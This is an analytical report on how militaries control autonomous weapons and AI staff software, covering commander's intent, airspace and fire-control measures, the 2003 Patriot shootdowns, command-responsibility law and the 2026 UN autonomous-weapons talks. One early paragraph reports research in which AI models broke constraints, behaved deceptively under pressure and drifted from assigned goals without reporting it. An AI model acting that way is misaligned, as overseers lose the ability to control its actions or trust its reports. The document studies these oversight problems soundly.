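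Gemma-2B, the smallest model, scored 100 per cent on both markings, and a model more than three times its size came last. The test may have rewarded following rules more than grasping a purpose, or ten commands may be too few to rank anything. Either way, the results don't support conclusions about much larger models. Neither do those of *WGSR-Bench*, a wargame benchmark from June 2025. It rated strategic reasoning in language models as being at an early stage, based on results from one Chinese model, and models have improved a great deal since then.

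A commander can become confident in a machine's behaviour, as Hepworth and colleagues put it, but the machine does not trust her in return. Its lack of trust hardly matters, because soldiers need to trust their commander partly out of fear of being blamed for an honest mistake, and software has no career that blame could damage. The commander's confidence is a harder problem, because it has to rest on how the machine behaved before, and the machine may have changed since.

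*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see whether they suit agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps with tools and a memory. It explains that a system with a memory keeps changing as it works, even if nobody installs an update. A commander who trained with it in March may have a somewhat different system in June.

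Memory also complicates shared understanding. In one invented scenario, software maintains the picture of what is happening at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, without marking which parts are sensor observations and which are its own inferences. The officer coming on duty and the software then appear to share an understanding, but she cannot tell how much of it is inferred.

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, but they cite non-military research in which many leading models broke constraints or behaved deceptively over several steps when experimenters pressured them to get results. They also cite tests in which models with high overall success coped badly when their goal changed halfway through, and evidence that agents can gradually drift from an assigned goal, for instance when they deliberate for a long time or have to keep track of a lot of text. None of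 these findings comes from a model carrying out a military commander's intent, but they give a commander good reason not to assume that software will report when it has gone beyond its orders.

### The case for machine-readable intent

Hepworth and colleagues argue that military robots need a commander's intent because constant control will often be impossible. An enemy will jam the link, or events will move too fast for an operator. A robot that has only a list of tasks will continue them after they stop making sense.

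A fictional story illustrates this. A soldier is badly wounded, helicopters cannot come, and the commander sends him to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle. She explains what she wants in ordinary speech and chooses one of three routes that the vehicle proposes. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent, and reports this to her. Then it meets a fallen tree. A detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle tries to notify her, but the message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, and she approves when she learns of it.

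A human driver who had lost radio contact would have been right to do the same. The story is not evidence that a machine would do so, because the vehicle's understanding was written into it. It does show what machine-readable intent might look like, with a purpose in plain language and numbers attached to the points where the commander wants a say. Engineers have also designed restricted languages for conveying intent to machines. One, JSwarm, borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia, and gives people a compact way to direct groups of robots.

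Another argument in favour is that an army could run a machine through Shattuck's exercise thousands of times before anyone relied on it, with a different blocked road or unexpected success each time, and compare its choices with the commander's. Company commanders could not practically be tested that often. The human standard is also not very high, on Shattuck's figures.

### The case against it

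Software that has misinterpreted a commander's intent can look just like software that is following it well. Richard and colleagues describe software that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might produce the same reordering because new intelligence has come in, which is what its owners want, or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent. The same is true of people, as Shattuck's three lucky guesses show, but a commander can question an officer and compare the answer with what she knows of him. Software can also produce a fluent explanation, but it may have little to do with how the software reached the decision.

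If four company commanders misunderstand an intent, they will probably do so in different ways, and one may notice that the others are acting oddly, whereas twelve drones with the same software could all make the same mistake at once. A machine that agreed with its commander more often than Shattuck's officers did could still be more dangerous, depending on what happened when it didn't.

When the fictional ambulance loses contact, it relaxes some of the commander's constraints. In an officer with years of training, that would be ordinary disciplined initiative. But an enemy who learned how the vehicle worked could loosen its limits just by jamming its radio, which would be very dangerous if the vehicle were an armed drone.

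Engineers could separate the two functions of intent. They could let a drone use intent to do less than its orders allow, for instance to call off an attack once the guns it was sent to destroy have gone, but not to do more. A misreading would then usually lead to a missed opportunity rather than an unauthorised strike. This rule would not suit every machine. The ambulance cannot just wait at the fallen tree, because the man inside would die, so somebody would have to decide before it left how far it may exceed its orders on its own.

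## Supervision during action and limits set in advance

Even good subordinates misread their commander's intent, so armed forces also use more direct means to keep units within bounds. They can monitor a unit and redirect it as it acts, or set limits in advance and let the unit work within them. The clearest names for these methods, positive control and procedural control, come from air operations.

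### Positive and procedural control

The current edition of AJP-3.3, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), puts one commander, usually the air commander, in charge of managing the airspace. This commander, called the airspace control authority, writes a plan and issues a daily airspace control order, and all parts of the force must comply with both. AJP-3.3 leaves the two methods to a subordinate volume, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024).

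Positive control requires radar, electronic identification, data links and radios so that controllers can track aircraft, identify them and talk to their crews. Under procedural control, planners divide airspace by volume and time, publish who may use each part, and rely on everyone to follow the plan.

Suppose a helicopter is flying back from the bridge while the brigade's guns fire across the valley. Under positive control, a controller sees it on radar and tells the pilot to turn left. Under procedural control, the pilot has read in that morning's order that the valley is closed below 3,000 feet from six until seven, and she flies around it without speaking to anyone.

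NATO describes a continuum between positive and procedural control. Positive control reduces risk the most but uses the most people and equipment, and mountains or shortages may rule it out for part of the area. When traffic is heavy, it may also be unable to cover everything in the air at once; NATO's examples are artillery fire and unmanned aircraft. Procedural control suits light traffic, land combat and places beyond radar coverage. Dynamic procedural control lies between the two. An organisation with a good picture of events adjusts the limits inside one block of airspace, for instance by opening the valley early because the guns have finished. This can take so many people and radios that a headquarters may not be able to keep it up for long.

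Procedures for positive control must include a way to fall back on procedural control if the radars or radios fail. For similar reasons, NATO prefers "centralised control and decentralised execution" in the air, and considers decentralised execution the best option for complex campaigns in which an enemy may cut the data links. "Control" here means that the commander keeps the authority to direct actions, so a pilot whose radio has died is still under centralised control even though nobody can regulate what she does.

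Small drones are difficult to control by either method. The U.S. Air Force cites their size, low altitude, weak electronic emissions and inability to see and avoid other aircraft. Because unmanned aircraft lack that ability, NATO calls it critical that they comply with the airspace control order. NATO also requires plans for lost or manipulated control links and position data. An enemy who feeds a drone a false position can lead it out of its permitted area while its software still places it inside.

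### Boundaries and fire support measures

A control measure is a boundary, line, zone, timing or permission that limits what a force may do. Boundaries are the simplest kind. B Company may move and fire inside its own boundaries without asking its neighbours, as long as it follows its other orders. Before it moves or fires across a boundary, it must coordinate with the unit on the other side. The commander above both units sets the boundary and can move it. If the radios fail, the boundary stays where it was, and a company chasing a beaten enemy has to stop there or risk being shelled by its neighbour.

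Fire support coordination measures govern who may shell or bomb what without further consultation. Some of them make firing easier:

- Beyond a *coordinated fire line*, guns and rockets on the ground may fire at any time, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set the line, without additional coordination.
- A *fire support coordination line* is usually further out. A land or amphibious commander sets it to show where others, such as air forces, must coordinate attacks that could affect her operations.
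- A *kill box* is a three-dimensional block of space in which aircraft can attack quickly because they need less coordination. The name suggests more licence than it gives, since the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply inside it.

A no-fire area, by contrast, forbids any fire into it. If the town by the bridge has a hospital, the brigade can draw a no-fire area around it. US doctrine allows two exceptions. The headquarters that set the area can approve a particular attack, and troops under fire from inside the area can defend themselves.

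The headquarters that sets a fire support measure normally also changes it, after consulting the units it affects. For airspace, NATO has subordinates send a formatted request to the airspace control authority. If the authority and the airspace users cannot settle a conflict, it goes to the joint force commander.

When communication fails, a unit can still obey the last measures it received, but an outdated permission can be more dangerous than an outdated prohibition. A gun crew that keeps respecting a no-fire area after the hospital there has moved out only loses a target, but if it keeps firing beyond a coordinated fire line after B Company has advanced past it, it may hit B Company. NATO therefore limits its airspace measures to the period of the order or another stated time. A time slot, for example, restrains some airspace users for a set period and then lapses automatically, so a unit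 with a dead radio has more freedom to act once the period ends. For a weapon that acts unattended, it would be safer for permission to attack to expire and prohibitions to stay in force. Some treaty proposals would limit such weapons by area and duration.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

NATO defines weapon control status as a weapon system's "degree of freedom" to engage targets in a given environment. Air-defence crews operate under one of three statuses. The table applies the meanings given in Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* to three aircraft.

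| Status | May fire at | Unidentified aircraft passing by | Confirmed enemy aircraft passing by | Aircraft attacking the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | anything not positively identified as friendly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons tight | only targets confirmed as hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons hold | only when under attack or on a formal order | No | Only on a formal order | Yes |

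Weapons free and weapons tight differ in what the crew should do when it can't tell whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Under weapons free it may fire, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is a permitted target. Weapons tight requires the crew to hold fire, which lets through an enemy who can hide his identity. NATO can also set up a weapons free zone around key facilities other than airbases, and friendly transit routes should avoid these zones.

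The air and missile defence commander, again usually the air commander, sets the weapons control procedures for the whole force. A battery that loses contact needs to know in advance which status will apply, and NATO wants the airspace plan to cover lost communications and lost identification equipment. Switching to hold, the most restrictive status, protects friendly pilots but exposes whatever the battery is defending, while staying at free, the least restrictive, has the opposite effect. The better choice depends largely on how many of the aircraft overhead are likely to be hostile.

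U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all weapon control procedures and rules of engagement, so the right column of the table is "yes" throughout. A battery may therefore fire even at weapons hold if its crew believes it is under attack. Whether the right extends to defending others depends on the instructions for the operation.

### Rules of engagement

Boundaries and zones apply to particular places, but rules of engagement apply wherever the force operates. NATO's definition of these rules covers the use of force and also actions that others might consider provocative. Pointing a missile battery's radar at an aircraft, for example, hurts nobody but may well make the pilot shoot.

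As at the bridge, only the North Atlantic Council can change NATO's rules, although a commander can usually order her own troops to be more restrained than the rules require. If the link fails, a soldier must still follow the rules she last received, and she cannot assume that her superiors would have granted the change she requested.

A shot has to satisfy every measure that applies to it. The company commander may not fire at an enemy vehicle in the no-fire area, even if it is beyond the coordinated fire line and inside her own boundaries. Limits defined by place and time are fairly easy to program into a drone, but the terms "hostile" and "under attack" are much harder to program because they require someone to judge what another person is doing.

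### What supervision and prior limits each miss

Supervision lets people respond to events that planners did not foresee. For example, an operator who sees a school bus turn onto the target road can call off the strike. But she needs a working link and enough time to use it, as the timing condition for control requires. Limits set in advance need no link during the action, but they cover only what somebody foresaw. They also have to reach the unit beforehand, because a battery cannot follow the day's order if it never receives it.

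A working link doesn't guarantee good supervision. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO, 1997). Controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights. The weather was clear, and the controllers' equipment appeared to be working.

For a machine that attacks by itself between human checks, a simple bound shows how the two methods combine. This is an illustration and not doctrine. Let *W* be the number of weapons available, *a* the highest rate of attack and *t* the time until the next check. Then

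attacks before the next check ≤ the smaller of *W* and *a* × *t* (rounded up)

For example, a drone with four missiles might be able to attack once every two minutes. If its operator checks it every ten minutes, its rate of attack would allow five attacks between checks, but it can make only four because it has four missiles. Checking every four minutes lowers the maximum to two. A drone that is itself the warhead can attack only once, however rarely the operator checks it. If an operator checks twelve of the four-missile drones together every ten minutes, their combined rate would allow 60 attacks between checks, but they can make only 48 because they carry 48 missiles.

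If the link fails, *t* has no known limit, and the drone can fire every missile it carries unless it runs out of fuel or a timer stops it first. The commander can no longer supervise the drone, but her decision about how many missiles to load still limits how many it can fire.

The bound limits the number of attacks, not deaths, so one missile in a crowded market can still cause a disaster. The bound also assumes that the person checking can recognise a wrong attack and prevent the next one. If she only glances at the screen and presses "continue", the checks do not limit the attacks.

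### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for surface-to-air missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

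Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery detected it, and the battery crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

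The crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence. The RAF's inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found gaps in almost every limit that was supposed to prevent the mistake:

- The Patriot's software classified missiles partly by their flight path, with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
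- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. A procedure existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but the aircrew would have had to know that theirs was broken.
- All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.
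- The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures. Whoever wrote them had not taken account of where the Patriots were and where their missiles could reach.

Better supervision might have made up for some of these gaps. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means that it worked apart from its headquarters. The crew, not the machine, decided to fire, based on a symbol on a screen and without a full picture of the airspace.

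The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the other Tornado had a working IFF. A crew that knew the two were flying as a pair would have been more likely to override the software. More time might also have helped, because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry found the American crew fully trained, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "inexperienced". Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

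Three days later, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, FlightGlobal reported. The pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design, but most air traffic in the Iraq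 war was friendly. There were nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties, which the board put at more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

If the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, nearly one in five of their targets was friendly, even though two wrongly destroyed aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. An operator who saw "hostile missile" on the screen therefore had far more reason to doubt it than the low error rate suggested. Trusting an automated judgement too readily, known as automation bias, is also a danger in staff software.

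The two inquiries recommended improvements to both kinds of control. The British inquiry recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The senior RAF commander who reviewed it added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of every IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for better IFF, better information sharing, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator oversight and control, which would mean changing the Patriot's software, displays and training.

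Giving operators more control makes sense only if they also get better information. A crew that had ten minutes to decide but saw the same misleading symbol might still have fired. The board also expected future wars to be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. Operators would then have less time for each decision, while the automatic mode could still shoot at friendly aircraft.

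### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons must always fire on a valid order, or the threat to use them is not credible, and must never fire without one, because that could start a nuclear war. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. In nuclear command, *positive control* means ensuring that forces can and will carry out an authorised order, and *negative control* means preventing any use without one. In air traffic control, "positive control" instead involves tracking aircraft on radar. If a government promised "positive control" over an armed drone, an air traffic controller would expect somebody to be watching and directing it, but a nuclear planner might expect it to fire reliably when ordered.

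"Positive control" had a third meaning during the Cold War. The US Strategic Air Command could send its nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union on warning of an attack, but the crews were to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. The Command first called this procedure "fail safe" and later "positive control", although its main purpose was restraint, which is closer to negative control in the vocabulary above.

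Nuclear forces use far more safeguards than other forces, but the safeguards meant to ensure that weapons always work when ordered interfere with those meant to ensure that they are never used without authority. For negative control, two people must act together to launch, and many weapons have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with a code. For positive control, the United States keeps alternative command posts and several radio systems so that an order can get through after an attack. Withholding the code from the crew protects against a rogue officer, but it also makes the weapon unusable if an enemy kills everyone who has the code. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower dealt with this risk partly by authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

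The UK still relies on instructions written in advance. Each prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each ballistic missile submarine, who is to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander can still read the letter if every communication link is lost, but nobody can correct it by then, and the prime minister has to imagine the circumstances in which the commander would open it.

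The bomber crews turned back if they heard nothing, but for a submarine commander a long enough silence can be part of the evidence that it is time to open the letter. Whoever programs an armed drone must also decide what it does when it receives no signal. Nuclear forces can safeguard that decision with codes, crews and constant rehearsal because they have relatively few weapons. A brigade with hundreds of cheap drones cannot do this for each one, so it will depend much more on the limits it sets before launch.

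## Control in the law of war and in rules on autonomous weapons

A commander who relies on limits set before launch may later have to explain to a court what her weapons did. Judges test for control by asking whether she could have stopped or punished the people who committed a crime, and her formal degree of authority does not settle that question. Diplomats negotiating rules for autonomous weapons use "control" in another sense, and after more than a decade of talks they still disagree about how much of it to require.

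### Responsible command

The law of war, now called international humanitarian law (IHL), assumes that armed forces have commanders who can make them obey it. Under Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state's armed forces are the organised forces "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". They must also have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law. A militia whose leader cannot discipline his fighters does not meet these requirements, and an enemy that captures them may be able to try them as criminals instead of holding them as prisoners of war.

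Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches of the law. Commanders must also ensure, at their own level, that their troops know the rules. These duties cover the troops under their command and "other persons under their control", such as a village militia that takes a brigade commander's orders without belonging to her army.

Much of this matches how military doctrine describes command. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not ratified the protocol, although they accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

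### When a commander is guilty of a subordinate's crime

Doctrine holds a commander responsible for whatever her subordinates do, but criminal law is narrower. Under the rule of command responsibility, a court can convict her over a crime that she neither ordered nor took part in. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- she was the superior of the people who committed the crime and had effective control over them;
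- she knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had already done so;
- she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish them.

The leading case concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia issued its judgment in November 1998 and ruled on the appeal in February 2001. The tribunal defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes.

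The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, because in practice the guards answered to him. His deputy, Hazim Delić, had influence over the guards, but the judges were not satisfied that he had a superior's power over them, so they convicted him only of crimes he took part in himself. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group, because the camp was not under his command. Prosecutors argued on appeal that substantial influence should be enough, but the appeal judges disagreed.

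Effective control therefore does not correspond to any one degree of authority in NATO doctrine. The general who held the drone squadron under operational control could not discipline its commander, but she could have ordered the squadron to land and reported him to his government. In later cases, the tribunal counted the power to start proceedings against an offender as evidence of effective control, so a court might well find that she had it. A court might also find that a colonel with full command on paper lacked effective control if his battalion had mutinied and ignored him for a week.

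Courts also differ over how much a commander has to find out. The Čelebići appeal judges held that a commander "had reason to know" only if she had information available that put her on notice. Unread reports of beatings in her office would count, but failing to look for information would not by itself make her guilty. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, has a stricter test for military commanders. Under Article 28 it is enough that a commander "should have known", and the court has read this as a duty to keep herself informed, which is closer to the doctrinal duty to check on subordinates.

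Article 28 applies to forces under a commander's "effective command and control" or "effective authority and control". For her to be responsible for their crimes, the crimes must also result from her "failure to exercise control properly". The article thus uses "control" for both the power to control people and the use of that power, much like the two senses that NATO conflates.

### The limits set by the Bemba appeal

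In October 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement, sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president defeat a coup attempt. Some of the troops murdered and raped civilians and pillaged their property. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba for these crimes as the troops' commander and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

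The majority found that the trial judges had convicted him partly over crimes outside the charges and had made serious errors in assessing his response to the reports of crimes. The trial judges had not taken proper account of how hard it is to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance, or of his argument that he had written to the Central African authorities to ask for an inquiry. They had also held it against him that he partly wanted to protect his movement's reputation. In the majority's view, a commander need not take every measure that somebody can think of afterwards, and may consider a measure's drawbacks and whether it would work.

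The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, and many lawyers feared that the ruling would reward commanders who stay far from their troops. The fear is reasonable, but under the ruling a remote commander still has to do what she reasonably can. The majority disputed the finding on what Bemba had failed to do, but did not overturn the finding that he had effective control.

### A machine commits no crime

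Suppose an autonomous drone over the far bank destroys a bus and kills twelve civilians. To convict the company commander through command responsibility, prosecutors would have to show that a subordinate committed a crime. War crimes require a state of mind, usually intent or knowledge, and the drone has neither in the legal sense. The International Criminal Court can also try only human beings. If the drone committed no crime, the commander cannot be convicted of failing to prevent one.

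The remaining elements fit no better. The commander may have been able to prevent the act by switching the drone off, but nobody can punish a drone. The duty to submit the matter to prosecutors doesn't fit either, because they can't prosecute a destroyed drone.

Campaigners use this difficulty to argue for human control. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, told negotiators that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama's delegate similarly argued at the UN talks that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law.

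The usual reply is that prosecutors don't need command responsibility here, because a commander who launches a weapon answers directly for her own attack, as she would if she had fired a gun. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, and must call off the attack if it would cause excessive civilian harm. If she sends a drone into a crowded town knowing that it cannot tell a bus from an army truck, she may have committed a war crime herself, whether or not the drone has a state of mind.

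The reply is correct but limited, and it leaves commanders responsible for the people who work with the machine. If the squadron commander learns that one of his operators keeps sending drones into a market on purpose, he must stop the operator and see that the operator is punished.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the commander had no bad intent. She launched the drone after reading a test report that it recognised buses, which she believed. Her army might court-martial her for negligence. Under Article 91 of the protocol, her state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. A war crimes conviction is much less likely. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness for some unlawful attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

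Ordinary weapons leave the same gap in criminal responsibility. The Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 did not commit war crimes, and neither does an artillery crew that makes an honest mistake. But a gunner usually knows what he is aiming at, while the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which vehicle it will hit, so there could be more deaths for which no one is criminally responsible. Rules on testing, training and limits would help to close the gap, because a commander who has to learn what the weapon does before she launches it cannot plead ignorance as easily.

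### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Since 2012 it has required that such systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and does not appear to have replaced it in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, so readers who rely on its wording may want to check for a later edition.

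The directive has no general requirement that a human control the weapon. The US delegation explained why in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks. An operator who controls every function of a weapon might still approve its suggestions by reflex and so exercise very little judgment. Conversely, a commander may think hard about when, where and why to use a homing missile that then steers itself. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the Pentagon believes the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the place.

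The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado illustrates the American argument. They operated the controls, but had little opportunity to exercise judgment because they had only one minute and a misleading symbol to go on.

Judgment without control can also fail, for instance if a school bus joins the target convoy after launch and the commander can't communicate with the weapon.

The directive's detailed requirements address part of this problem. Testers must show that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones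 that defend a base or a ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack.

The main weakness is that the Pentagon promises only to design weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment, which they may not do. A separate provision requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. This helps, but the department still decides for itself what counts as appropriate.

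### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It caught on in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal CCW meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. The United States helped draft them, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy.

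The word "meaningful" was useful because it excluded control by a bored operator who just presses "approve". Human Rights Watch (2018) called for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, and regarded this as equivalent to banning weapons without it. A state could therefore support a ban by saying it favoured control, which sounds less hostile to technology. By September 2020, many governments that wanted new law were proposing to prohibit weapons that do not allow such control, according to *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School.

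States that endorse "meaningful human control" still disagree about which autonomous weapons to prohibit. China also says that these weapons must stay under such control, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes. But in 2018 China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as combining several features, including that nobody can terminate them after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China little.

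The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, even Article 36 now treats the phrase as an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to give it substance. That seems right, since "meaningful" is too vague for a weapons designer to build to, unlike a time limit or a list of permitted targets.

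### From the rolling text to the September report

Between 2024 and 2026 the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) tried to write those specific rules. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" during the negotiations. Under the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to ensure that the weapons comply with international law.

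It then lists measures. States should operate the weapons "under a responsible chain of command and control", in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks that a weapon can make on its own. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should deactivate or destroy itself. A later section refers to a "responsible chain of human command and control". Commenting on that phrase, Stop Killer Robots stressed that such chains must always be human.

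Officially, the group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair had asked delegates that day to "stop the clock", and they finished early on Saturday. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the agreed text was not yet public. Delegates discussed the text at a meeting a week later. The last column of the table relies on their remarks, as given in the automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The transcript is not an official record.

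| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment"; Italy's delegate said people exercise it directly or indirectly |
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | A ban on their use | Brazil said that the report fell short of this ban |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Panama and Cuba said that ethical considerations were gone |
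| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements |
| Legal review after a modification | A review if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | France listed this as missing; the United States said the group ran out of time |
| Accountability | Nobody can transfer it to machines; states must ensure that individuals answer | The report covers the subject; Mexico wanted a more robust result |

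Brazil's delegate complained that the report lacked references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which he said all earlier versions of the rolling text had contained. None of those words is in the December version, so they must have come from other drafts. France found "clear prohibitions" in the same report that Brazil thought diluted. It is also unclear from the speeches whether the words "responsible chain of command and control" survived, so quoting them as September's wording requires checking the report itself.

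Delegates argued at length about changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" in the main requirement, as the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. "Human" seems to cover both nouns in the old phrase, but it covers only the second in the new one. Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human, and the United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns.

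Greece accepted the new order because the draft made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. The word "indirectly" may matter more. If a person sets a boundary and a time limit in the morning and the drone's software enforces them in the afternoon, the person has controlled the drone indirectly. Airspace planners would call that procedural control. Bangladesh worried that the wording would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

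Delegates also argued about which weapons the text covers. In another United Nations transcript, from shortly before adoption, the chair recorded his understanding that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a category of targets from a specific group chosen by the people planning the attack. If the company commander has spotted four guns and sends a drone to destroy those four, it may fall outside the definition. If she sends it to attack any gun it finds in the valley, the definition covers it, because the drone selects which guns to attack.

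### How much control the text requires

Türkiye stated before adoption that it would join the consensus only on certain understandings. It reads the references to control and human judgment as creating no legal standard beyond existing IHL and no obligation for a state to keep a weapon under "constant direct human control" throughout its use. It takes "must" in the report to restate obligations that a state already has, which for Türkiye exclude those in Additional Protocol I. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

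Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but many of them shared its view on constant control. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could meaningfully intervene while the system is operating. Canada thought people could exercise control before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, the law requires humans to control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Both the ICRC and Türkiye say that they are describing existing law, but they disagree about how demanding it is.

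The ICRC's objections concerned the measures. It called them a minimum that states could not treat as optional, whereas Canada saw them as neither existing nor cumulative obligations. The ICRC also asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the draft no longer included. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives "by nature". A howitzer is a military objective by nature, but a school that the enemy uses as a headquarters is one only by use. It loses that status when the headquarters moves out, and a drone might not detect the change.

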